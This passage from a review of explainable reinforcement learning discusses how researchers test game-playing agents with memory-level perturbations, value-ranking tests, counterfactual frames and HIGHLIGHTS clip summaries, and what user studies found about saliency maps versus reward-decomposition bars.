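*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents by changing the game's state, as earlier work did, but in many more games. Its collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. HackAtari makes each change by overwriting values in the game's memory during play, so the game itself still draws the picture.

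Pong shows why such tests are necessary even when a map marks the right objects. In earlier work, Delfosse and colleagues found that maps of a Pong agent highlighted the ball and both paddles. The agent had learned to estimate the ball's height from the position of the built-in opponent's paddle, which moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The maps were also consistent with an agent that watches the ball and keeps track of its opponent.

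Blüml and colleagues tested agents for this shortcut by making the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should make no difference to a player who watches the ball. A DQN's average score fell from 19 to −15, on a scale from −21 (total defeat) to 21 (perfect win). The score of an agent trained with PPO fell from 18 to −15. IMPALA, another actor-critic agent with a more complex network, fell only from 9 to 6, so not every agent depended on the shortcut.

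A large fall in the score does not always identify a particular shortcut. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and one variation stops all the cars, which makes crossing easy. The DQN's score still fell from 27 points to 0. The agent may have relied on the movement of the cars, or the unfamiliar scene may have disrupted its play in some other way.

The outcome can also depend on the exact change. Beylier and colleagues found that their DQN agents failed almost completely when the Breakout bricks changed colour. The DQN that Blüml and colleagues tested scored 123 with normal bricks and 144 with all-red bricks, a difference well within the uncertainty. The two studies used different agents, and the colour changes may also have differed in size, because a standard DQN receives grey-scale images, in which two colours can look almost alike.

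### Can a Space Invaders agent ignore the obstacles?

Because their selective map did not highlight the obstacles, Huber and colleagues inferred that the agent ignored them. Removing the obstacles would test this, but the final score alone would be hard to interpret. Even an agent that ignored the obstacles might lose more lives without them, because they would no longer block enemy fire.

A better test of the agent's attention would compare the actions it chooses in the same saved states with and without the obstacles. No extra shot would have had time to land, so any change in the action would come from what the agent saw. To test whether good play needs the obstacles, researchers could train a new agent in a game without them and compare its final score with the original agent's.

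HackAtari can remove all the obstacles, but the published comparison covers only versions that shift them right by one or three pixels. Each score below is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Agent | Normal game | Shifted 1 pixel | Shifted 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| MDQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
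| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

DQN and its variants MDQN and i-DQN, which choose actions by Q-values, all lost most of their score after a shift of three pixels. The two actor-critic agents lost much less, and their results are uncertain enough that they may have lost nothing. People did better with the same shift than on the normal game, but they always played the shifted version last, after practising the normal one, so practice may account for some of the gain.

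These results are a reason to doubt the interpretation of the selective map, since Huber and colleagues also used an agent that chooses actions by Q-values. The results don't refute that interpretation, because the two agents were different. They also don't show that the DQN used the obstacles as cover. It may have used them as landmarks to locate itself, or learned to fire through gaps that had moved.

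### Predicting how values should rank

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, test claims about an agent without saliency maps. They change one part of a state, predict how the agent's state values should rank if it has learned a certain rule, and count how often the prediction holds.

The agent plays Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in which it can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. If the agent has only learned to associate diamonds with reward, a diamond should raise the state value whether or not the agent has the pickaxe. If it has learned that it needs the pickaxe, the state with both a diamond and the pickaxe should have a higher value than the three states in which one or both are missing. The state with both had the highest value in 3,330 of 3,483 cases (95.6%), compared with 25% expected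 from a random ranking.

A perturbation map could mark both the diamond and the pickaxe without showing that they are valuable only together. Testing the agent with both objects, with each one alone, and with neither shows this.

The same approach revealed that the agent uses a full inventory as a sign that little reward remains. This heuristic is usually right, because each achievement in Crafter earns its main reward only once. Naderi and colleagues swapped only the inventories between early and late states from the same episode. In 89.1% of 10,000 pairs, the agent gave both states a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one.

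They take these results as evidence that the agent has an implicit model of its world. The agent's values do follow some of the game's rules, but a network could learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together precede a reward without modelling how the world works. The diamond test also used only states immediately before the agent collected its first diamond. The agent received a list of symbols instead of an image, so applying the method to agents that act from pixels would require changing the game and redrawing the screen, as HackAtari does.

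### Generating an image that changes the action

Researchers can also pick a different action and look for a situation in which the agent would choose it. A counterfactual explanation, as Gajcin and Dusparic use the term, describes how an input could change so that the system makes a different decision. For an agent that acts from images, the explanation can be a generated frame that resembles the real one but leads to a different action. Saulières notes that such explanations remain under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

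*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) shows the original frame, the generated frame and an image that highlights their differences. In one example from Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a building, the agent climbs in the generated frame because the enemy above it is gone. A saliency map could mark the enemy but would not show what the agent would do without it. The highlights alone were hard to interpret in this game because the whole tower moves down the screen as the player climbs.

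*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports a method that works with any type of agent and changes the agent's action more reliably than the only earlier method for images, while altering less of the frame. In a user study, its images significantly improved people's understanding of different agents' strategies but did not help them judge how far to trust the agents. People were also not satisfied with the explanations, possibly because some images contained unnatural artefacts.

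Those artefacts cause the same problem that Atrey and colleagues found with blurring, since a generated frame may also be one the game could never draw. If the agent's action changes, the cause might be the missing enemy or an unnoticed flaw in the image. Making the same change in the game's memory would distinguish the two.

*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) combines generated images with saliency maps. A map identifies the most influential pixels in the agent's recent observations, and a generative model concentrates its changes on those regions. This keeps the changes small, but if the map misses a region that the agent relies on, the model is unlikely to alter that region. A selective map would narrow these regions further and increase that risk.

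Other work generates an earlier situation instead of altering the current frame. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a model that starts with the action a user expected and generates a preceding state in which the agent would have taken that action. In a user study, these states significantly improved participants' ability to identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. This method comes closer than a heatmap to explaining a decision whose cause lies outside the current frame.

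*Look Back* (2026) generates frames that show what would have happened in Chrome's dinosaur game after a different action, with the same random events as in the original run. It uses these frames to train agents, not to explain their behavior, but keeping the random events the same would also make it easier to attribute a difference in outcome to the action. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

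## Choosing which moments to show, and what viewers learn

An episode would produce thousands of maps even if each one were sparse and faithful. A strategy summary reduces the number by showing a few short clips of the agent's play, with or without maps on top. The choice of clips matters because, as Amir and Amir (2018) explain in *HIGHLIGHTS*, a summary that only shows a self-driving car following an uninterrupted highway would give viewers little idea of what it does when another car enters its lane. They compare a summary to the videos that scouting agencies make of athletes, but say it should also include failures.

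### How much depends on one action

Amir and Amir look for states in which a wrong action would cost the agent a lot. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a).

Take two invented states from Ms. Pac-Man, each at a crossroads with four possible moves.

| Situation | Left | Up | Down | Right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
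| No ghost nearby | 52 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Ghost close on the right | 20 | 19 | 18 | 4 | 16 |

The agent's expected score is far higher in the quiet state, but which way it turns there hardly matters. Next to the ghost, one move would lose it 16 points. Changes that affect every action equally make no difference, as with SARFA's scores for regions of an image.

### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm builds a summary while the agent plays. With the settings that Amir and Amir used, it works as follows:

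1. Let the agent play, and keep its latest 40 states and actions in a buffer.
2. Calculate the importance of each new state.
3. Add the state to the summary if there are fewer than five clips so far. Otherwise, add it only if it is more important than the least important state in the summary, which it then replaces.
4. After ten more steps, save the buffer as the clip for that state. The clip covers the 29 steps before the state, the state itself and the ten steps after it.
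5. Ignore new states until 50 steps have passed since the last addition, so that clips do not overlap.
6. Continue through 50 simulated games.

The result is 200 steps of play, which would last about 13 seconds at 15 decisions a second. A five-minute game has 4,500 decisions.

Building the summary during play saves computing time and memory, but the algorithm can miss a more important state during the 50-step pause. If a state with an importance of 10 enters the summary and one with an importance of 16 follows 20 steps later, the algorithm skips the second. Similar states will probably recur over 50 games, but a rare event may not. The published pseudocode also doesn't empty the buffer between games. If the agent made a fatal mistake fewer than ten steps before the end of a game, the clip would continue into the next one.

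The most important states often resemble one another, so the five clips may all show much the same thing. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state's importance only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose four clips show ghosts chasing the player, with importances of 16, 15, 14 and 13, and the fifth shows the player reaching a power pill, with an importance of 6. A new chase has an importance of 13.5. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pill clip with the new chase. If the new chase most resembles the one with an importance of 15, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would reject it and keep the power pill clip.

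Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for different numbers of episodes. These agents calculated Q-values from seven game features instead of an image. In two experiments, one with 40 people and one with 48, participants used the summaries to choose the better of two agents. Huber and colleagues report that people chose correctly significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with randomly chosen clips or the first clips of play, and that the diversity variant improved the results further.

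### What the measure misses

The importance of a state depends on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous might give the four moves in the second state Q-values of 20, 19, 18 and 19. The importance would then be only 2, so the summary would probably leave out the moment just before the agent dies. The measure selects moments when the agent expects its choice to matter, so it is least reliable for finding the mistakes that a developer most wants to see.

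Errors can also make a state look more important than it is. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, and some are nearly interchangeable, such as left and up-left. When Huber and colleagues trained three agents on it for their 2021 study, two clearly avoided certain actions. An agent learns little about actions that it rarely tries, so their Q-values can be arbitrarily low. The researchers therefore replaced the lowest Q-value with the second-highest:

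I(s) = highest Q-value − second-highest Q-value.

This version instead favours states with one clearly best action, and can miss those with one disastrous action. In the table above, both states would have an importance of 1, because the player next to the ghost has three safe moves. The measure also depends on the agent having neglected the duplicate actions. If the network had learned that left and up-left are equally good, the gap between them would be close to zero even when every other move was fatal.

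Amir and Amir acknowledge that the original measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions. With more actions, random errors are more likely to make one of the Q-values unusually high or low, which widens the gap.

A slow plan may have no single important moment, because differences in Q-values reflect a change to only one action, and the agent can often correct one mistake at the next step. In Breakout, one badly aimed shot at the tunnel might lose the agent half a point, while abandoning the tunnel might lose it a hundred. No single shot would have high importance, but a ball about to drop past the paddle would. A HIGHLIGHTS summary could therefore show five narrow saves and leave out the strategy that earns most of the points.

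The clips also do not show how often each situation occurs. An agent that meets a ghost once an hour could have the same summary as one that meets a ghost every minute.

Some agents have no Q-values, such as the actor-critic agents of Greydanus and colleagues, whose critic estimates only the state value. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) presents a way to choose clips from recordings of an agent's past behaviour without access to its Q-values. One version trains a classifier to imitate the agent using only the clips in a candidate summary, then scores the summary by how well the classifier predicts the agent's actions in other states. This could favour clips of a slow plan, because it rewards clips that help predict ordinary actions. But a classifier may not learn from the clips as a person does. Huber and colleagues cite earlier studies in which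 summaries were more helpful for predicting an agent's actions when the selection method matched how people reasoned, and how people reasoned varied with the context.

Clips are only one form of summary. Saulières counts 29 works that summarise policies, of which 13 use sequences of play and eight use individual critical states. Six others use Shapley values to measure the influence of features across many states. The remaining two compare two agents by looking for states where their performance or preferences differ. Someone choosing between agents may find such a comparison more useful than two separate summaries, which might show unrelated situations.

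### Learning which steps decided the reward

Other methods estimate how much each step contributed to the final reward, instead of relying on the agent's Q-values. Cheng and colleagues divide these methods into those that learn from recorded episodes and those that interact with the environment.

EDGE (Guo and colleagues, 2021) fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to a set of recorded episodes and their rewards, and uses it to explain the policy as a whole. AIRS (2023) uses a neural network to estimate how much each state contributed to the final reward in a particular episode. The Deep State Identifier (2023) learns to predict an episode's total reward, then masks states to find which ones the prediction depends on. All three depend on the quality of the recorded episodes, and Cheng and colleagues note that this limits what the methods can establish about states missing from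 the recordings.

The interactive methods change what the agent does. In a lazy-MDP (2022), the agent has an extra action that hands the decision to a default policy. The important steps are those where the agent chooses for itself, although the survey reverses this and calls these steps unimportant. StateMask (2023) trains a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones while changing the final reward as little as possible. Steps where the action can be replaced are not critical.

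StateMask could handle the Breakout tunnel better than HIGHLIGHTS. Replacing one shot with a random action would do little harm, but replacing all of them would prevent the tunnel, so the second network would have to leave some shots unchanged. StateMask also would not depend on the agent's Q-values being accurate. However, it requires many more episodes of play, and someone must still turn the scores into a summary that people can follow. In StateMask's own user study, a coloured bar behind each frame showed the frame's importance.

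### A study of clips and heatmaps

Huber, Weitz, André and Amir tested in 2021 whether people learn more from well-chosen clips, from selective maps, or from both. They recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw one of four kinds of video:

- randomly chosen clips (33 people)
- randomly chosen clips with maps (34 people)
- clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (33 people)
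- clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps (33 people).

Random selection favours situations that occur often. To reduce the effect of a lucky or unlucky selection, the researchers made ten sets of random clips and assigned them at random. The maps came from the argmax rule and appeared in green over the game.

The videos showed three deep Q-networks trained on Ms. Pac-Man for five million steps with different rewards. The regular agent received the game's usual points. The power-pill agent received a reward only for eating power pills, which briefly make the ghosts edible. The fear-ghosts agent received the usual points but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

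The researchers recorded 10,000 steps for each agent and selected five states, using the revised measure of importance for the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries. They compared the pixels of the candidate states to avoid near-duplicates. Each clip showed the chosen state, the ten steps before it and the ten after it, a total of 21 steps instead of the 40 in the 2018 study. At four frames per step and 30 frames a second, a clip lasted about 2.8 seconds.

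Participants read the rules of the game, played it and passed a quiz. Those in the map groups also passed a quiz about saliency maps. Everyone received $4 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

In the retrospection task, participants watched a summary of each agent, described its strategy in their own words and selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. The choices were Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue (edible) ghosts and cherries. Two of the researchers had written the answer key before the study. Participants earned a point for each object they selected that was connected to the agent's goal or was its main source of information, and lost a point or half a point for each of their other selections. An independent coder sorted the written descriptions into categories, which the researchers scored similarly.

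In the comparison task, participants saw summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, repeating this for all three pairs. The correct answer was the agent with the higher average game score over the 10,000 recorded steps. The videos hid the score.

The researchers left five people out of the retrospection task analysis and 11 out of the comparison task analysis because they had not watched enough of the videos.

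### Better clips helped more than maps

| Result | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object score, total for three agents | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction in the retrospection task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

People who saw random clips without maps chose the better agent 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose it about 70% of the time, with or without maps.

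The researchers measured the size of each difference with the rank-biserial correlation. This pairs every person in the first group with every person in the second. It is the share of pairs in which the person from the first group scored higher, minus the share in which the person from the second group did. A value of 0 means neither group tended to score higher, and 1 means everyone in the first group scored higher than everyone in the second.

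| Comparison | Object score | Choice between agents |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips, both without maps | 0.34 (p = 0.008) | 0.30 (p = 0.014) |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips, both with maps | 0.58 (p = 0.00003) | 0.13 (p = 0.180) |
| Adding maps to random clips | p = 0.965 | 0.21 (p = 0.062) |
| Adding maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | p = 0.514 | p = 0.307 |

The choice of clips made a significant difference in three of the four comparisons, while adding maps made no significant difference in any. The better clips also significantly raised satisfaction in the retrospection task, but the maps did not.

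Huber and colleagues describe two effects of the maps as marginally significant. Maps improved results in the comparison task from 54% to 65%, and adding them to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips raised the average score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088, effect size 0.195). The evidence for both effects is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested only for improvement, and testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-values. They also ran nine tests of the maps' effects, so chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.1.

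A possible harm is also easy to miss because the tests were one-sided. Adding maps to random clips cut the object score by half. The p-value for an improvement was 0.965, which means a p-value of about 0.035 for a decline, and that is stronger evidence than there is for either benefit. The decline could still be chance, since the researchers had not predicted it. But the maps may have drawn viewers' attention to objects near the player that had little to do with the agent's goal.

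The improvement in the written descriptions is harder to interpret because of how they were scored. It came mainly from people who wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man, which counted as correct for all three agents. The argmax maps tend to highlight that area, so people could earn the point by describing where they saw green. Doing so shows that they could read the map, but they learned something true about the agent only if the map was accurate.

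Most people justified their answers by describing how the agent played. In the map groups, fewer than a third of the justifications mentioned the green areas in the retrospection task, and even fewer did in the comparison task. One participant wrote, "The green highlights didn't seem to help much." Another wanted them bigger or more prominent, and a third mentioned a learning curve.

Some people misread the maps. In pilot studies, participants thought an agent was good when its attention was widely spread, because it seemed to consider more information. Huber and colleagues explain that the agent had not yet learned what was important. One participant in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an agent that looked around more or one that focused on a small area.

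People with more knowledge of AI may have benefited more from the maps. Seventeen participants in the comparison task had taken an AI course or did AI research. Of these, those shown HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips averaged 2.5 correct choices out of three with maps and 1.6 without. Each group had only four or five such people, so this is at most a reason for a larger study.

### Dividing a Q-value into kinds of reward

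Reward decomposition divides the Q-value among kinds of reward instead of parts of the image. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind, written Q_c, and chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a), summed over the kinds of reward c.

In an invented Ms. Pac-Man state, the agent moves left for the following reasons.

| Kind of reward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pills | 14 | 18 |
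| Power pills | 6 | 2 |
| Blue ghosts | 5 | 2 |
| Being caught | −1 | −12 |
| Total Q-value | 24 | 10 |

There are more normal pills on the right, but the agent predicts a loss of 12 points there from being caught. A saliency map might mark the ghost on the right without showing whether the agent treats it as a threat or as food. The agent uses the numbers in the table to choose its action, so they match its calculation. But it learns these numbers during training, and its predictions can be wrong.

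In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and bars for the kinds of reward. They showed 124 people who were not AI experts an agent playing a simple real-time strategy game. One group saw the maps, another saw the bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. A later journal article on the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, describes the maps as explaining the agent's focus of attention.

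Huber and colleagues report that the bars significantly improved people's descriptions of the agent's strategy, both alone and combined with maps. The effect of the maps alone was only marginally significant (p = 0.086). When people predicted the agent's next action, the maps gave no clear advantage.

In both studies, the benefit of saliency maps narrowly missed statistical significance on the same kind of task, and together these results suggest a small benefit more strongly than either would alone. In a short 2022 account of their study, Huber and colleagues point out that Anderson and colleagues had in effect chosen meaningful moments for their participants. This may be why the maps in Anderson and colleagues' study seemed to help, while in the 2021 study the descriptions improved only with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

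Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeated the design of the 2021 study with bars in place of maps. After exclusions, they had 127 participants in a study using a highway driving simulation and 159 in another using Ms. Pac-Man. Participants had to work out each agent's top priorities, such as whether it favored driving fast over staying in the right-hand lane.

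The groups without bars watched clips, while the groups with bars saw only a still image of each important or randomly chosen state, because the bars take time to read. Even so, in both studies, people with bars identified the agents' priorities significantly more often than those with either kind of clip (p < 0.02 for the highway and p < 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man).

Choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS mattered less than in 2021. Without bars, it helped in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not significantly on the highway. With bars, it made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For a driving agent that slightly preferred speeding up to changing lanes, the success rate with bars was 55% for HIGHLIGHTS states and 44% for random states, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. With clips alone, the success rate was 26% for HIGHLIGHTS clips and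 18% for random clips.

The bars succeeded partly because participants had to rank the kinds of reward that an agent preferred, and the bars showed how much of each kind it expected. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well. Neither study included saliency maps, so the comparison with maps is indirect. The experiment by Anderson and colleagues is better evidence for that comparison because it tested maps and bars on the same task.

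### User studies since 2025

Recent user studies have tested other alternatives to heatmaps. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports two user studies, with 20 and 21 participants, on explaining agents that work together. In the first, each participant saw both a new kind of summary and a simpler one. Participants were better at answering questions about how the agents coordinated their tasks when they had the new summary.

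*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* reports a larger study, in which generated states helped people find the causes of an agent's failures. The study randomly assigned 37 people to see the explanations and 33 to a control group. *From Actions to Words* (2025) proposes summaries in words and uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study. None of these three studies tested whether selective saliency maps help people, so they do not explain the weak result from 2021.

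### Why did the maps add so little?

Huber and colleagues emphasise poor presentation as the explanation. The agent made a new decision every four frames, and the video blended each map into the next to reduce flicker. Each map therefore appeared in its final form for only one frame, or a thirtieth of a second. Participants could pause the video, but many may not have known when. Anderson and colleagues used still images, which are easier to study.

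However, video may be only part of the problem, since the maps in Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout videos seemed to help students identify the better agent. Those maps revealed a row of hint pixels that stayed in the same place throughout the game, which is much easier to follow than a patch moving through a maze.

Participants may also have had too little time to learn how to read the maps. Each summary contained about 14 seconds of play, and the comments about a learning curve and the results for people with AI experience fit this explanation. The map groups also did not spend noticeably longer on the tasks than the others, although they had more to look at. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a method in which people watch demonstrations of a policy, take regular tests and see more demonstrations when they answer incorrectly. Researchers could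 teach people to read saliency maps in the same way before testing whether the maps help.

Better presentation and more practice would not help if the maps lacked the necessary information. The sanity check found that argmax maps hardly distinguish between actions, so even an expert might not be able to tell from such a map why the agent turned left. The chess study suggests that the type of map can matter a great deal. Its maps also served as hints, and only SARFA's helped the players.

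Finally, viewers may not have needed the maps for the questions they had to answer. A clip of an agent heading straight for a power pill shows its goal without a map. Huber and colleagues found that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips helped people identify an agent's goals, while the maps helped them identify where it was looking. In the comparison task, people only had to say which agent scored more points, which they can judge from how well the agents play. The Breakout students couldn't use performance to tell their two agents apart, because both played equally well and differed only in what they used to decide.

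This last explanation fits the evidence best, since it accounts for both the weak result in Ms. Pac-Man and the improvement in Breakout. But the maps' failure to distinguish between actions may also have contributed, and the 2021 study cannot separate the two explanations because it used only one type of map. In a new experiment, researchers could give people either argmax or SARFA maps on still images, after the same training, and ask them about agents with different goals and about agents that behave alike but rely on different parts of the screen. If both types of map helped only with the agents that behave alike, the type of question people were asked would matter most. If only SARFA's maps helped, the argmax maps would be the problem.
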